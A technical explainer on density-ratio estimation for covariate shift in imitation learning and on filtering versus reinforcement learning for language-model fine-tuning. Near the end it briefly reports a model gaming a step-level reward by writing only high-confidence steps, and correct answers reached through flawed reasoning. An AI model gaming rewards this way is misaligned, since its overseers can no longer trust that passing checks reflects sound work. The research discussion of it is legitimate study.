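The KL divergence on the sampler's text did not reveal these collapses. That text contains the states the old policy reached, so an engineer who wants to detect a collapse should also check the current policy on text it has just written.

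## Estimating the density ratio when the probabilities are unknown

Some data, such as camera images, comes without recorded probabilities. To reweight it, an engineer has to estimate the density ratio from two samples of states, one from the training data and one from deployment.

The most straightforward approach, described in *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021), is to fit a density to each sample and divide one by the other. The division magnifies errors wherever the training density is small. If the true training density at some state is 0.001 and the fitted one is 0.0002, the weight is five times too large. Fitting two densities is also harder than necessary. A density over road images has to account for clouds, trees and parked cars, even if the two samples differ only in where the car sits in its lane. Most methods therefore estimate the ratio directly, since anything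 equally common in both samples cancels out of it.

### Three ways to fit the ratio

The most common method trains a classifier on equal numbers of states from the two sources. Its output $d(x)$ is the probability that the state $x$ came from use. By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier gives

$$d(x)=\frac{\tfrac12\,p_{\text{use}}(x)}{\tfrac12\,p_{\text{use}}(x)+\tfrac12\,p_{\text{train}}(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}=r(x).$$

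In the driving example, the expert drifts 1% of the time and the policy drifts 10% of the time. For a drifting state, $d=0.10/0.11\approx 0.909$ and the ratio is 10. For a centred state, $d=0.90/1.89\approx 0.476$ and the ratio is 0.91.

If the samples differ in size, the result must be multiplied by the number of training states divided by the number of states from use. With 1,000 expert states and 100 policy states, each sample would contain about 10 drifting states. The classifier would output 0.5 for them, which gives a ratio of 1 before the adjustment and 10 after it. The classifier's outputs must also be well calibrated, because 0.95 and 0.99 lead to the same classification but to weights of 19 and 99.

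Graves, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning robust driving policies without online exploration*, used the classifier method on actions. Their recordings came from several people and an automatic controller, so the probability of each recorded action was unknown. They trained a classifier to distinguish the recorded actions from uniformly random ones, then multiplied $d/(1-d)$ by the known uniform density to get the denominator for their importance weights. They point out that such weights correct for the choice of action in each state but not for how often each state occurs.

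KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, looks for a function $\hat r$ that makes $\hat r\,p_{\text{train}}$ as close as possible to $p_{\text{use}}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{use}}\,\|\,\hat r\,p_{\text{train}})=\text{constant}-\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[\log \hat r(x)].$$

Minimising this means maximising the average of $\log\hat r$ on the sample from use. Scaling up $\hat r$ would raise that average without limit, so KLIEP also requires $\hat r$ to average 1 on the training sample. The true ratio has this property, as *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) states. If $\log\hat r$ is a linear function of chosen features, apart from the normalising constant, the objective is concave and gradient ascent finds the best solution, as *Direct Learning of Sparse Changes in Markov Networks by Density Ratio Estimation* (2013) explains.

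Least-squares fitting minimises the squared error in the ratio. The true ratio is unknown, but it drops out because $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\hat r\,r]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[\hat r]$:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\hat r^2]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[\hat r]+\text{constant}.$$

If $\hat r$ is a weighted sum of fixed functions, solving one set of linear equations gives the weights. This version is called uLSIF. In the driving example, it minimises $\tfrac12(0.01a^2+0.99b^2)-(0.1a+0.9b)$, where $a$ is the weight for drifting and $b$ the weight for being centred. The minimum is at $a=10$ and $b\approx 0.91$, and KLIEP gives the same values. The two methods give different results when the data is limited or the chosen functions can't represent the true ratio.

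Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, compared the three methods on a Portuguese bank's marketing data, which changed over time, and on census data from five pairs of US states. With default settings, the two kernel methods, KLIEP and uLSIF, gave nearly constant weights. Their effective sample size was about 97% of the real one, so they corrected almost nothing. The classifier's effective sample size was between 9% and 28% of the real one. Because the kernel methods weren't tuned, the comparison is weak evidence about which method is best, but it shows that a high effective sample size can mean the estimator failed to find the shift.

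Computing the effective sample size from an estimated ratio can also give a value that is too high. In a test where the true ratio was known, Enabe and Provasi fitted a neural network to the ratio between two normal distributions whose means were two standard deviations apart. The true effective sample size was 1.8% of the data, but the network's weights gave 4.3% because the network underestimated the largest weights.

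On the census data, weighting with Enabe and Provasi's network reduced the error in the target state by 1.4% to 5.9% for four pairs of states, but increased it for Florida to Alaska. They also calculated upper limits on the error that should have held at least 95% of the time. The limits held in every run for the three shifts where the proportion of positive labels stayed about the same. For the shifts where that proportion moved by 6, 14 and 42 percentage points, the limits held in 40%, 30% and none of the runs. Enabe and Provasi attribute this to changes in $p(y\mid x)$, which no weight on inputs can correct. That is plausible, but a change in inputs alone can also change the proportion of positive labels, and capping the weights at 5, as they did, may have left such a change partly uncorrected.

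### When the classifier separates the samples perfectly

The classifier method fails when the classifier makes no mistakes. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates this with normal distributions centred at $m$ and $-m$, whose ratio is $e^{2mx}$. With $m=3$ and 100 samples from each, there is a 76% chance that every sample falls on its own side of zero. Making a logistic classifier steeper then always reduces its loss, so its slope keeps growing during training even though the correct slope is 6. If the slope reaches 12, the estimated ratio at $x=1$ is about 163,000 instead of 403.

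When the training data is expert demonstrations, the classifier learns to assign each one a probability near 1 of having come from the expert, so all the weights fall towards zero. Dividing the weights by their average doesn't help, because a few arbitrary states then get most of the weight. An engineer can reduce this problem by hiding timestamps and anything else that identifies the source but doesn't affect the right action from the classifier.

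Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call a gap too wide for a single classifier a density chasm. In their experiments, classifiers typically worked when the KL divergence was below about 20, using natural logarithms. Beyond that, exponentially more data brought only a linear reduction in error. The threshold depends on the sample size, since the example with $m=3$ has a divergence of only 18. Their solution is to insert intermediate distributions that gradually turn one into the other, and multiply the ratios between neighbours:

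$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_K(x)}=\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{K-1}(x)}{p_K(x)}.$$

Six steps that each move the mean by 1 would cover the gap between $-3$ and $3$, with a divergence of only 0.5 per step. The method needs samples from the intermediate distributions but no formula for them. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) describes a later version with infinitely many steps, which performed better and doesn't require choosing the number of steps.

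Telescoping introduces its own covariate shift, because each classifier trains on two neighbouring distributions but is then used to score data from the far ends. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) instead trains one classifier to tell all the distributions apart. It also criticises *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, which passes the data through an invertible network before estimating the ratio, because an invertible transformation can't bring two distributions closer together. That method performed poorly in the 2023 paper's experiments.

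### Relative ratios and recent theory

Another remedy is to estimate the relative weight, $r_\lambda=r/((1-\lambda)+\lambda r)$, directly from the samples. This weight can't exceed $1/\lambda$, even where the ordinary ratio is infinite. In *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011), estimates from 300 samples per distribution tended to improve as $\lambda$ increased. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) shows that least-squares fitting still has a simple exact solution. But relative weights correct only part of the shift. With $\lambda=0.5$, drifting states would make up 1.9% of the weighted demonstrations instead of 10%.

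Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, estimate the relative ratio, cap it slightly below its maximum, and convert it back:

$$r(x)=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,r_\lambda(x)}{1-\lambda\,r_\lambda(x)}.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the relative ratio is twice the output $d$ of a balanced classifier, so converting it to a weight uses the same formula, $d/(1-d)$, and is just as sensitive when the ratio is near its maximum of 2. A relative ratio of 1.90 gives a weight of 19, and one of 1.98 gives a weight of 99, which is why the cap is necessary.

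Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated ratio is at most proportional to

$$n^{-\frac{\iota}{2\iota+1}\left(1-\frac{4}{m}\right)},$$

apart from a factor for the confidence level. Here $n$ is the number of unlabelled states from each distribution, $\iota$ measures how smooth the relative ratio is, and $m$ is a power of the true ratio whose average over the training data is finite. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the ratio was bounded or known exactly. The theorem formally allows any $m$ above 2, but the bound shrinks with more data only if $m$ is above 4. With $\iota=1$ and $m=8$, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. If all powers have finite averages, the factor approaches 8.

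The method needs far more unlabelled states than labelled examples to learn almost as fast as it would with a known ratio. With $\iota=1$ and all powers finite, 10,000 labelled examples would require about a million unlabelled states from each distribution, ignoring constants. That is realistic for web text, but in robotics a million of those states would have to come from running the policy. The theory still requires every state that occurs in use to be in the support of the training data.

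### Two corrections in opposite directions

Imitation papers use "correction" for two procedures, one of which can raise a state's weight while the other lowers it. Suppose one dataset contains only expert driving, and another is 10% expert driving and 90% novice driving. The novices and the learner both drift 10% of the time.

| Method | Data to reweight | Target distribution | Weight on a drifting state |
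|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE | Expert demonstrations | The learner's | 10 |
| Discriminator-weighted cloning | Expert and novice demonstrations | The expert's | 0.11 |

ALICE assumes that the labels are right and changes how much each state counts. Discriminator-weighted cloning mainly removes bad labels, using a classifier (the discriminator) that recognises expert data. Even if it works perfectly, the result is ordinary behavioural cloning on expert data. Drifting is still rare in that data, so the method doesn't correct the shift that the learner's own mistakes cause.

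### Reweighting demonstrations towards the learner

Spencer and colleagues designed ALICE for the Goldilocks regime, where the learner can't reproduce the expert exactly but the expert visits every state the learner will reach. Some error is unavoidable there, and the weights increase the penalty for errors in states the learner visits often.

The difficulty is circular. The weights depend on how often the policy drifts, but the policy depends on the weights used to train it. One solution is to train a separate policy for each time step. The states at step 5 depend only on the policies for steps 1 to 4, so an engineer can run those in a simulator, estimate the weights for step 5 and train the fifth policy. This is impractical for long tasks. The alternative trains a single policy in rounds:

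1. Run the current policy in a simulator and record the states it reaches.
2. Estimate the density ratio between those states and the expert's.
3. Weight the expert's demonstrations by the ratio, and add the resulting loss to the losses from earlier rounds.
4. Train the next policy on the combined loss and return to step 1.
5. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the first policy drifts 10% of the time and the second 4%, drifting states get a weight of 10 in the first round and 4 in the second. The third policy trains with the average weight, 7. Keeping the old losses prevents the weight on drifting states from dropping sharply as soon as one policy stops drifting.

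The procedure resembles DAgger but needs no new expert labels. Running the policy in the simulator produces the states it visits, and the existing demonstrations provide the correct actions. The simulated states must look like the recorded ones, or a classifier will separate the two samples by their appearance.

If $\varepsilon$ is the weighted error rate on the demonstrations and $\xi$ is the average absolute error in the estimated ratio, then

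$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+Tu(\varepsilon+\xi).$$

With $T=80$, $u=1$ and both errors at 0.01, the extra cost is at most 1.6. Giving every state a weight of 1 in the driving example would make $\xi$ 0.18 and raise the bound to about 15. The error in the ratio has to be measured in absolute value, because otherwise positive and negative errors would cancel and a constant weight of 1 would count as a perfect estimate. The weighted error rate may be higher than the ordinary one, because it emphasises the states where the learner does worst.

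Spencer and colleagues also analyse a loss that compares the states the learner reaches next with the expert's, instead of comparing actions. This loss doesn't need a bounded density ratio, but the learner must be able to return to the expert's distribution of states within one step. Combining it with the density ratio gives a bound of $T(\varepsilon+u\xi)$, where $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost, multiplies only $\xi$, the error in the ratio.

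ALICE has little experimental support. It starts from behavioural cloning, and Spencer and colleagues say that cloning's good results on the standard benchmarks left no room for improvement. They call for benchmarks where the learner can't represent the expert but the expert still covers the relevant states. Song and colleagues later used walking tasks in which the learner observed less than the expert. These tasks meet the first condition.

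### Reweighting mixed data towards the expert

*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) considers a dataset in which a fraction $\alpha$ of the trajectories are corrupted, along with a small reference set of trajectories known to be clean. A discriminator learns to tell the two sets apart. Each trajectory in the main dataset gets the weight $d/(1-d)$, clipped to between 0.001 and 2, where $d$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the trajectory came from the reference set. The policy then trains on the weighted main dataset, and the reference set is used only to determine the weights.

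The experiments used four simulated robots and four kinds of corruption: noisy actions, noisy states, shuffled next states and inverted rewards. According to Pandian and Baheri, the weighted policy kept more than 80% of its original performance when up to 60% of the trajectories were corrupted. It beat the best of three other methods in 93% of comparisons. When every trajectory had noisy actions, it scored more than 10,000 on HalfCheetah, one of the robots, while plain cloning scored about 2,500.

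The theory doesn't support all of these results. The true weight of a clean trajectory can be as high as $1/(1-\alpha)$:

| Corrupted trajectories | Highest possible true weight | Effect of a maximum of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | None |
| 50% | 2 | None |
| 60% | 2.5 | Can introduce bias |
| 80% | 5 | Can introduce bias |
| 100% | No finite limit | Theory doesn't apply |

Capping the weights at 2 is therefore guaranteed to introduce no bias only if at most 50% of the trajectories are corrupted. Above that, how much the bias matters depends on how different the corrupted trajectories are from the clean ones. If the discriminator separates them perfectly, every clean trajectory should have the same weight, so capping that weight at 2 doesn't change their relative importance. Even with 80% corruption, the corrupted trajectories would then have only 0.2% of the total weight. The bias matters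 more when clean and corrupted trajectories overlap.

Pandian and Baheri also say that their guarantee doesn't depend on the contamination rate, provided the maximum weight $c$ is high enough. But the required $c$ rises with contamination, and the term for the discriminator's error grows with $(1+c)^2$. Increasing contamination from 50% to 80% raises the required $c$ from 2 to 5, which quadruples that term.

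At 100% corruption, the dataset contains no clean trajectories to give more weight to. A perfect discriminator would give every trajectory the minimum weight of 0.001, and equal weights are the same as plain cloning. The reported gap between 10,000 and 2,500 therefore can't come from recovering clean data. The weights might favour the less damaged trajectories, but the experiments don't test this. The reference set also came from an expert, while the main data came from "medium" benchmark datasets, so the discriminator may have learned to recognise skill as well as corruption.

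The results for inverted rewards raise a related problem. Behavioural cloning doesn't use rewards, so inverting them doesn't harm the training targets. But the discriminator takes the rewards as input, so it can reject trajectories whose actions are good. That may be why the weighted policy kept only 80% to 90% of its performance on two of the robots.

The DICE family of methods estimates corrections from recorded transitions, without running the policy. DICE stands for distribution correction estimation. Its methods work with the stationary distribution $d(s,a)$, which describes how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, with later steps counting less. Any such distribution has to satisfy

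$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $P$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount for later steps. The equation requires visits to a state to equal the runs that start there plus arrivals from other states. For example, a car can't spend a third of its time on motorway exits without also spending time on motorways.

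DualDICE uses this constraint to evaluate a policy from old data, and ValueDICE uses it for imitation. DemoDICE can add imperfect demonstrations to the expert's. The imitation methods train a policy to match the expert's stationary distribution, which becomes a problem if the expert's recordings are a skewed sample of it.

### Weighting for the worst case

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* addresses such skewed samples with a method called DrilDICE. All the recorded actions are the expert's, but some states are over-represented, perhaps because a sensor often failed in summer. There is no sample from the right distribution, so nobody can estimate the density ratio directly. DrilDICE instead trains the policy for the worst plausible distribution:

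$$\min_\pi\max_d\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[\ell(\pi(s),\pi^*(s))\big]-\kappa\,D_f(d\,\|\,d_{\text{data}}).$$

The distribution $d$ must satisfy the DICE constraint, and the divergence $D_f$ penalises its distance from the data with strength $\kappa$. Without these restrictions, the worst-case $d$ would put all its weight on the state with the largest error.

The inner problem has an exact solution for the weights. Let $\nu(s)$ be the multiplier that enforces the constraint, and define

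$$e(s)=\ell(\pi(s),\pi^*(s))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s), \qquad w(s)=\max\!\left(0,\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{e(s)}{\kappa}\right)\right).$$

A state gets a high weight if the policy makes a mistake there or if the state leads to others where mistakes are serious. Training alternates between updating $\nu$ and updating the policy. The choice of divergence determines how sharply the weights respond to $e/\kappa$. When $e/\kappa=0.4$, the chi-squared divergence gives a weight of 1.4, while the smoothed total variation distance that DrilDICE uses gives 2.1.

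The experiments tested DrilDICE on Four Rooms, a small grid world, and on three simulated robots. In the scores below, 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert. DR-BC also trains for a worst case but doesn't apply the DICE constraint. OptiDICE-BC applies the constraint but favours states where the loss is low.

| Task and skew in the data | Plain cloning | DR-BC | OptiDICE-BC | DrilDICE |
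|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms, 40% of data from Room 3 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Hopper, rebalanced by state | 35.4 | 36.7 | 8.6 | 67.1 |
| Walker2d, rebalanced by state | 22.9 | 45.1 | 8.1 | 73.7 |
| HalfCheetah, rebalanced by state | 38.0 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| HalfCheetah, mostly late time steps | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 5.7 |

DrilDICE had the highest average score in 17 of the 18 robot settings where the researchers changed the balance of states or actions, and in 11 of the 12 where they sampled time steps unevenly. DR-BC beat plain cloning in only 9 of those 18 settings, which suggests that the constraint matters. In Four Rooms, OptiDICE-BC came within 1.2 points of DrilDICE in all eight settings, although it favours the easiest states instead of the hardest. Most of the improvement there probably came from the constraint, not from training for the worst case.

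The results for the robots also depend heavily on the choice of divergence. With a smoothed chi-squared divergence, DrilDICE's score on the rebalanced Walker2d data fell from 73.7 to 30.5. The same change often helped OptiDICE-BC, raising its score on the Hopper data from 8.6 to 24.4, so the main comparison understates how well that method can perform.

Worst-case weighting would be risky with bad labels, because a policy that correctly ignores a wrong label appears to make a mistake, and the method then gives that label more weight. The researchers excluded noisy demonstrations for this version of the method. They also made sure the data covered the relevant states by adding an example of every state in Four Rooms and complete expert trajectories for the robots. The experiments therefore test whether DrilDICE can handle states that are too rare in the data, but not states that are missing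 from it.

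## Keeping or discarding whole samples

Discarding a sample is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Weighting samples by a density ratio makes the training data match a chosen distribution, whereas keeping only the samples a verifier accepts produces a distribution that depends on both the verifier and the policy.

### The distribution that filtering produces

Accepted answers follow the same kind of distribution as the successful trajectories of Lauffer and colleagues' student, which is the policy's own distribution conditioned on acceptance. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it is

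$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y),$$

where $R$ is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest, and $Z$ is the acceptance rate.

Every accepted answer is $1/Z$ times as likely under $q$ as under $\pi$, so the KL divergence depends only on the acceptance rate:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\frac{1}{Z(x)}=-\log Z(x).$$

If the verifier accepts 25% of the policy's answers to a prompt, the divergence is 1.39 nats. At 90% acceptance it is 0.11, and at 10% it is 2.30. The divergence measures how far the policy would move on that prompt if training made it match the distribution of accepted answers exactly. The reverse divergence is infinite because the policy produces some answers that have zero probability under $q$.

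Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a model's own correct answers cause little forgetting relies on $q$ being the closest distribution to the policy that always passes. To see why it is, take any distribution $p$ over accepted answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is zero only if $p=q$, but $q$ contains only answers the policy could already write. If the policy never solves a prompt, the filter keeps no training samples for that prompt.

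### From STaR to current practice

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this kind of filtering in *STaR* to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to reason in words. The model wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer for each question, and they kept the reasoning that led to the correct answer. They then fine-tuned the original model on this reasoning and repeated the process with the fine-tuned model. For questions the model got wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model reached 68.8% without this hint step and 72.5% with it, compared with 60.0% when trained to answer without any reasoning.

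Zelikman and colleagues also pointed out that their filter approximates reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=Z(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The middle expression is the policy gradient, and the last is the gradient of supervised training on the accepted samples, multiplied by the acceptance rate. Sampling each prompt equally often and keeping every accepted answer therefore gives the policy gradient without computing any reward beyond accept or reject.

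The two are equal only for fresh samples from the current policy. STaR doesn't meet this condition, because it takes the most likely answer to each question instead of a random sample, makes many updates on the same data, and includes answers from a model that has seen the solution.

Later methods mostly changed where the samples come from and how often they are collected. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) describes three. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning collects many correct solutions per question, ReST alternates between sampling and offline reinforcement learning, and ReST-EM repeats a simpler loop of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning.

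In 2026, developers use filtering alongside reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical tasks, applies filtering between two rounds of reinforcement learning. The model from the first round writes four candidate solutions per query, and those that pass the filter are used to train a fresh copy of the pre-trained model, which then enters the second round. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, fine-tunes in rounds before reinforcement learning. Each round restarts from the same base model and uses the verified trajectories from all rounds so far. Much of this data comes from older policies, so the equality with the policy gradient no longer holds.

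### How close filtering comes to reinforcement learning

When the samples come from an older policy $\pi_0$, supervised training on the accepted ones still raises a lower bound on the expected reward, as Qin and Springenberg (2025) explain in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. The proof, which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes out, uses the fact that $u\ge 1+\log u$ for any positive $u$:

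$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_0}R\right]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_0}\right)R\right].$$

Apart from constants, the right-hand side is the usual fine-tuning objective on accepted samples. The two sides are equal when $\pi_\theta=\pi_0$, at the start of training, and the gap between them grows as training proceeds. Suppose $\pi_0$ passes 25% of the time and training makes the new policy match the accepted samples perfectly. Each accepted answer is then four times as likely as before. The expected reward is 1, but the bound is $0.25\,(1+\ln 4)\approx 0.60$.

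Qin and Springenberg's variant, iw-SFT, tightens the bound by multiplying each sample's loss by a density ratio between the current policy and a reference. A model trained with it scored 66.7% on AIME'24. A later paper, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), reports that iw-SFT behaved much like that paper's method during training but had lower final scores.

Fine-tuning on an expert's demonstrations is further from reinforcement learning than fine-tuning on the policy's own samples. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on demonstrations amounts to a policy gradient in which each demonstration has an extra weight of one divided by its probability under the policy. If the policy would write the expert's answer 1% of the time, that weight is 100. Fresh samples from the policy don't need this weight.

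Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared filtering with reinforcement learning when the policy keeps generating new samples. They trained two models on about 860,000 mathematics problems with four answers per problem. RAFT is plain training on the accepted answers, and RAFT++ adds the clipped density ratios common in reinforcement learning. Reinforce gives each answer a reward of 1 or −1, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. The scores are averages over three benchmarks:

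| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Reinforce without all-right and all-wrong problems | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of RAFT++'s policy had also fallen faster, so it was exploring fewer kinds of solution.

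Xiong and colleagues argue that GRPO outperforms Reinforce mainly because it ignores problems where every sampled answer is wrong. On such a problem, Reinforce makes all four answers less likely but has no correct answer to make more likely. This can't be the full explanation, because a version of Reinforce that subtracted each problem's average reward, which also cancels the contribution of these problems, did no better than the original.

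Chaudhry found a much larger gap. The task was to take a range of integers, apply a series of filters and operations to it, and report one number. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 67.3% before training, 69.6% after training with filtering, and 78.8% after GRPO. Both methods used the same 100 training problems of mixed difficulty and the same number of sampled answers. Filtering took all its answers from the untrained model and trained on them several times. On a related set of problems, resampling twice from the improving model recovered about 30% of the gap. If filtering works like reinforcement learning only while its samples are fresh, we would expect this difference between the two studies, although their tasks and number of problems also differed.

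### Right answers from unsound reasoning

If a policy answers 40% of questions correctly, 30% through sound reasoning and 10% by luck, a verifier that checks only the final answer accepts all 40%. A quarter of the accepted samples therefore contain unsound reasoning. The filter can't change this proportion because it preserves the relative probabilities of the samples it accepts.

The filter still removes a lot of bad reasoning. If every wrong answer also came from unsound reasoning, the unsound share falls from 70% of the policy's answers to 25% of the training data. Whether the remaining quarter does harm depends on how unsound reasoning reaches right answers. In this example, it does so one time in seven. If that rate holds on new questions, a policy that matches the accepted data would get about 79% of them right, and the next round of filtering would remove most of the remaining unsound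 reasoning. Similarly, *RL-STaR* (2024) proves that wrong steps become rarer in the training data with each round, under simplifying assumptions that include the model starting out better than random at each step.

But some flawed methods give the right answer to a particular question every time. A student might cancel the sixes in 16/64 and get 1/4, and repeating the question wouldn't expose the mistake. Filtering never removes such a method as long as the training questions stay the same.

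Measurements suggest that correct answers often contain flawed reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to check the reasoning behind correct answers to mathematics problems. It found a flawed step in 20% to 40% of them, depending on which of three models had written the answers. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct answers stayed near 30%. These figures depend on the model used as judge, and they found that many smaller judges flagged trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

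Sampling more answers doesn't solve this either. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that using more computation on each problem did not significantly reduce the frequency of right answers with wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that making sampling more random made such answers more common, and in arithmetic the model's written working eventually became meaningless. They also warn that questions with few possible answers produce many poor explanations. On a yes-or-no question, a model that reasons soundly 40% of the time and guesses otherwise is right 70% of the time, and 43% of its accepted answers are guesses.

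In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read "at most 16" as "below 16", then trained it on its own solutions whose final answers matched a correct key. Two errors can cancel when the model counts the numbers within the limit. For the list 4, 9, 16, 17, a solution that leaves out 16 but includes 17 still gives the correct count of three. Of 840 accepted solutions, 11% included a number above the limit and 29% began by stating the misreading.

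In the run with the largest improvement, the model went from 3% to 88% correct on questions where the misreading mattered. But it had also begun to count the next number above the limit when the limit wasn't in the list. Its score on questions of that type, where the old misreading gives the correct answer, fell from 37 to 23 out of 50. The model may have learned this rule from the accepted solutions, but Chauhan and colleagues couldn't distinguish that explanation from others. For example, almost all the training questions had the limit in the list, so they gave no evidence against the rule.

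The direct remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Ding and colleagues do this with a small model trained to find errors. A correct answer earns 1 if its reasoning is sound and 0 if it is flawed, and a wrong answer earns −1. Training then compares each reward with the average for the question. While wrong answers outnumber sound ones, the average is below 0, so training still makes flawed answers more likely. This reverses once sound answers outnumber wrong ones. The method raised accuracy on all three benchmarks and added less than 20% to the training time. A finer-grained reward, based on the share of correct steps before the first error, worked badly because the model learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the rest.

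*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts flawed solutions with correct answers into six types. In one type, the solution jumps to the right result with no intelligible derivation. The paper's remedy is to grade solutions against a rubric.

### When easy prompts crowd out hard ones

Filtering can also change the mix of prompts the policy trains on, even if every accepted answer is sound. If the filter accepts 90% of answers to an easy prompt and 10% of answers to a hard one, ten samples from each leave, on average, nine examples of the easy prompt and one of the hard prompt. If both prompts are equally common in use, the filter has caused covariate shift in the strict sense.

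If prompts originally follow the distribution $p(x)$ and the average acceptance rate is $\bar Z$, then after filtering they follow

$$p_{\text{filtered}}(x)=\frac{p(x)\,Z(x)}{\bar Z}, \qquad\text{so the density ratio is}\qquad \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{filtered}}(x)}=\frac{\bar Z}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\bar Z$ is 0.5, so the easy examples need a weight of 0.56 and the hard one a weight of 5. An engineer can divide each example's loss by the number of accepted answers to the same prompt, which gives every prompt the same total weight. But the one hard example then has half the total weight, and the effective sample size of the ten examples falls to 3.6.

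An alternative is to cap the number of accepted answers per prompt. A cap of one balances the data but discards eight good answers. With a cap of four, the hard prompt needs about 40 attempts to fill its quota. There is a 35% chance that ten attempts at the hard prompt all fail. More attempts could still produce an accepted answer, but weights can't help a prompt that has none.

Balancing the prompts also changes the objective. For a single update on fresh samples, nine examples against one is what maximising average accuracy requires, because each prompt's policy gradient already contains the factor $Z(x)$. Dividing by the acceptance rate removes that factor and gives

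$$\frac{\nabla_\theta Z(x)}{Z(x)}=\nabla_\theta\log Z(x),$$

so training maximises the average logarithm of the acceptance rate. Going from 10% to 20% on a hard prompt then counts as much as going from 45% to 90% on another. The case for balancing is stronger when training passes over fixed data several times, since the policy would otherwise spend most of those passes fitting the wording of answers to questions it can already solve.

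*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a different weight, equal to one minus the policy's current success rate on the prompt. The method is for fine-tuning on correct reference answers, but the same weight would balance this example. The nine easy samples would get 0.1 each and the hard one 0.9, so both groups would total 0.9. With acceptance rates of 60% and 10%, the totals would be 2.4 and 0.9, so the weight generally corrects the imbalance only partially.

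Chaudhry's experiment shows how large the imbalance can be. The mixed set contained 34 hard problems out of 100, and each problem got 192 attempts. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed the filter, or 7%, were for hard problems, and five of the 100 problems had no correct answer. On hard test problems, the models trained on filtered answers scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, little or no better than the untrained model's 29.0%, while GRPO reached 58.0% after training on the same mixed set.

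Chaudhry suggests that a cap per prompt might narrow this gap but did not test one. A cap probably wouldn't close the gap, because GRPO also led by 8.4 points when all 100 training problems were easy and their acceptance rates were much more similar.

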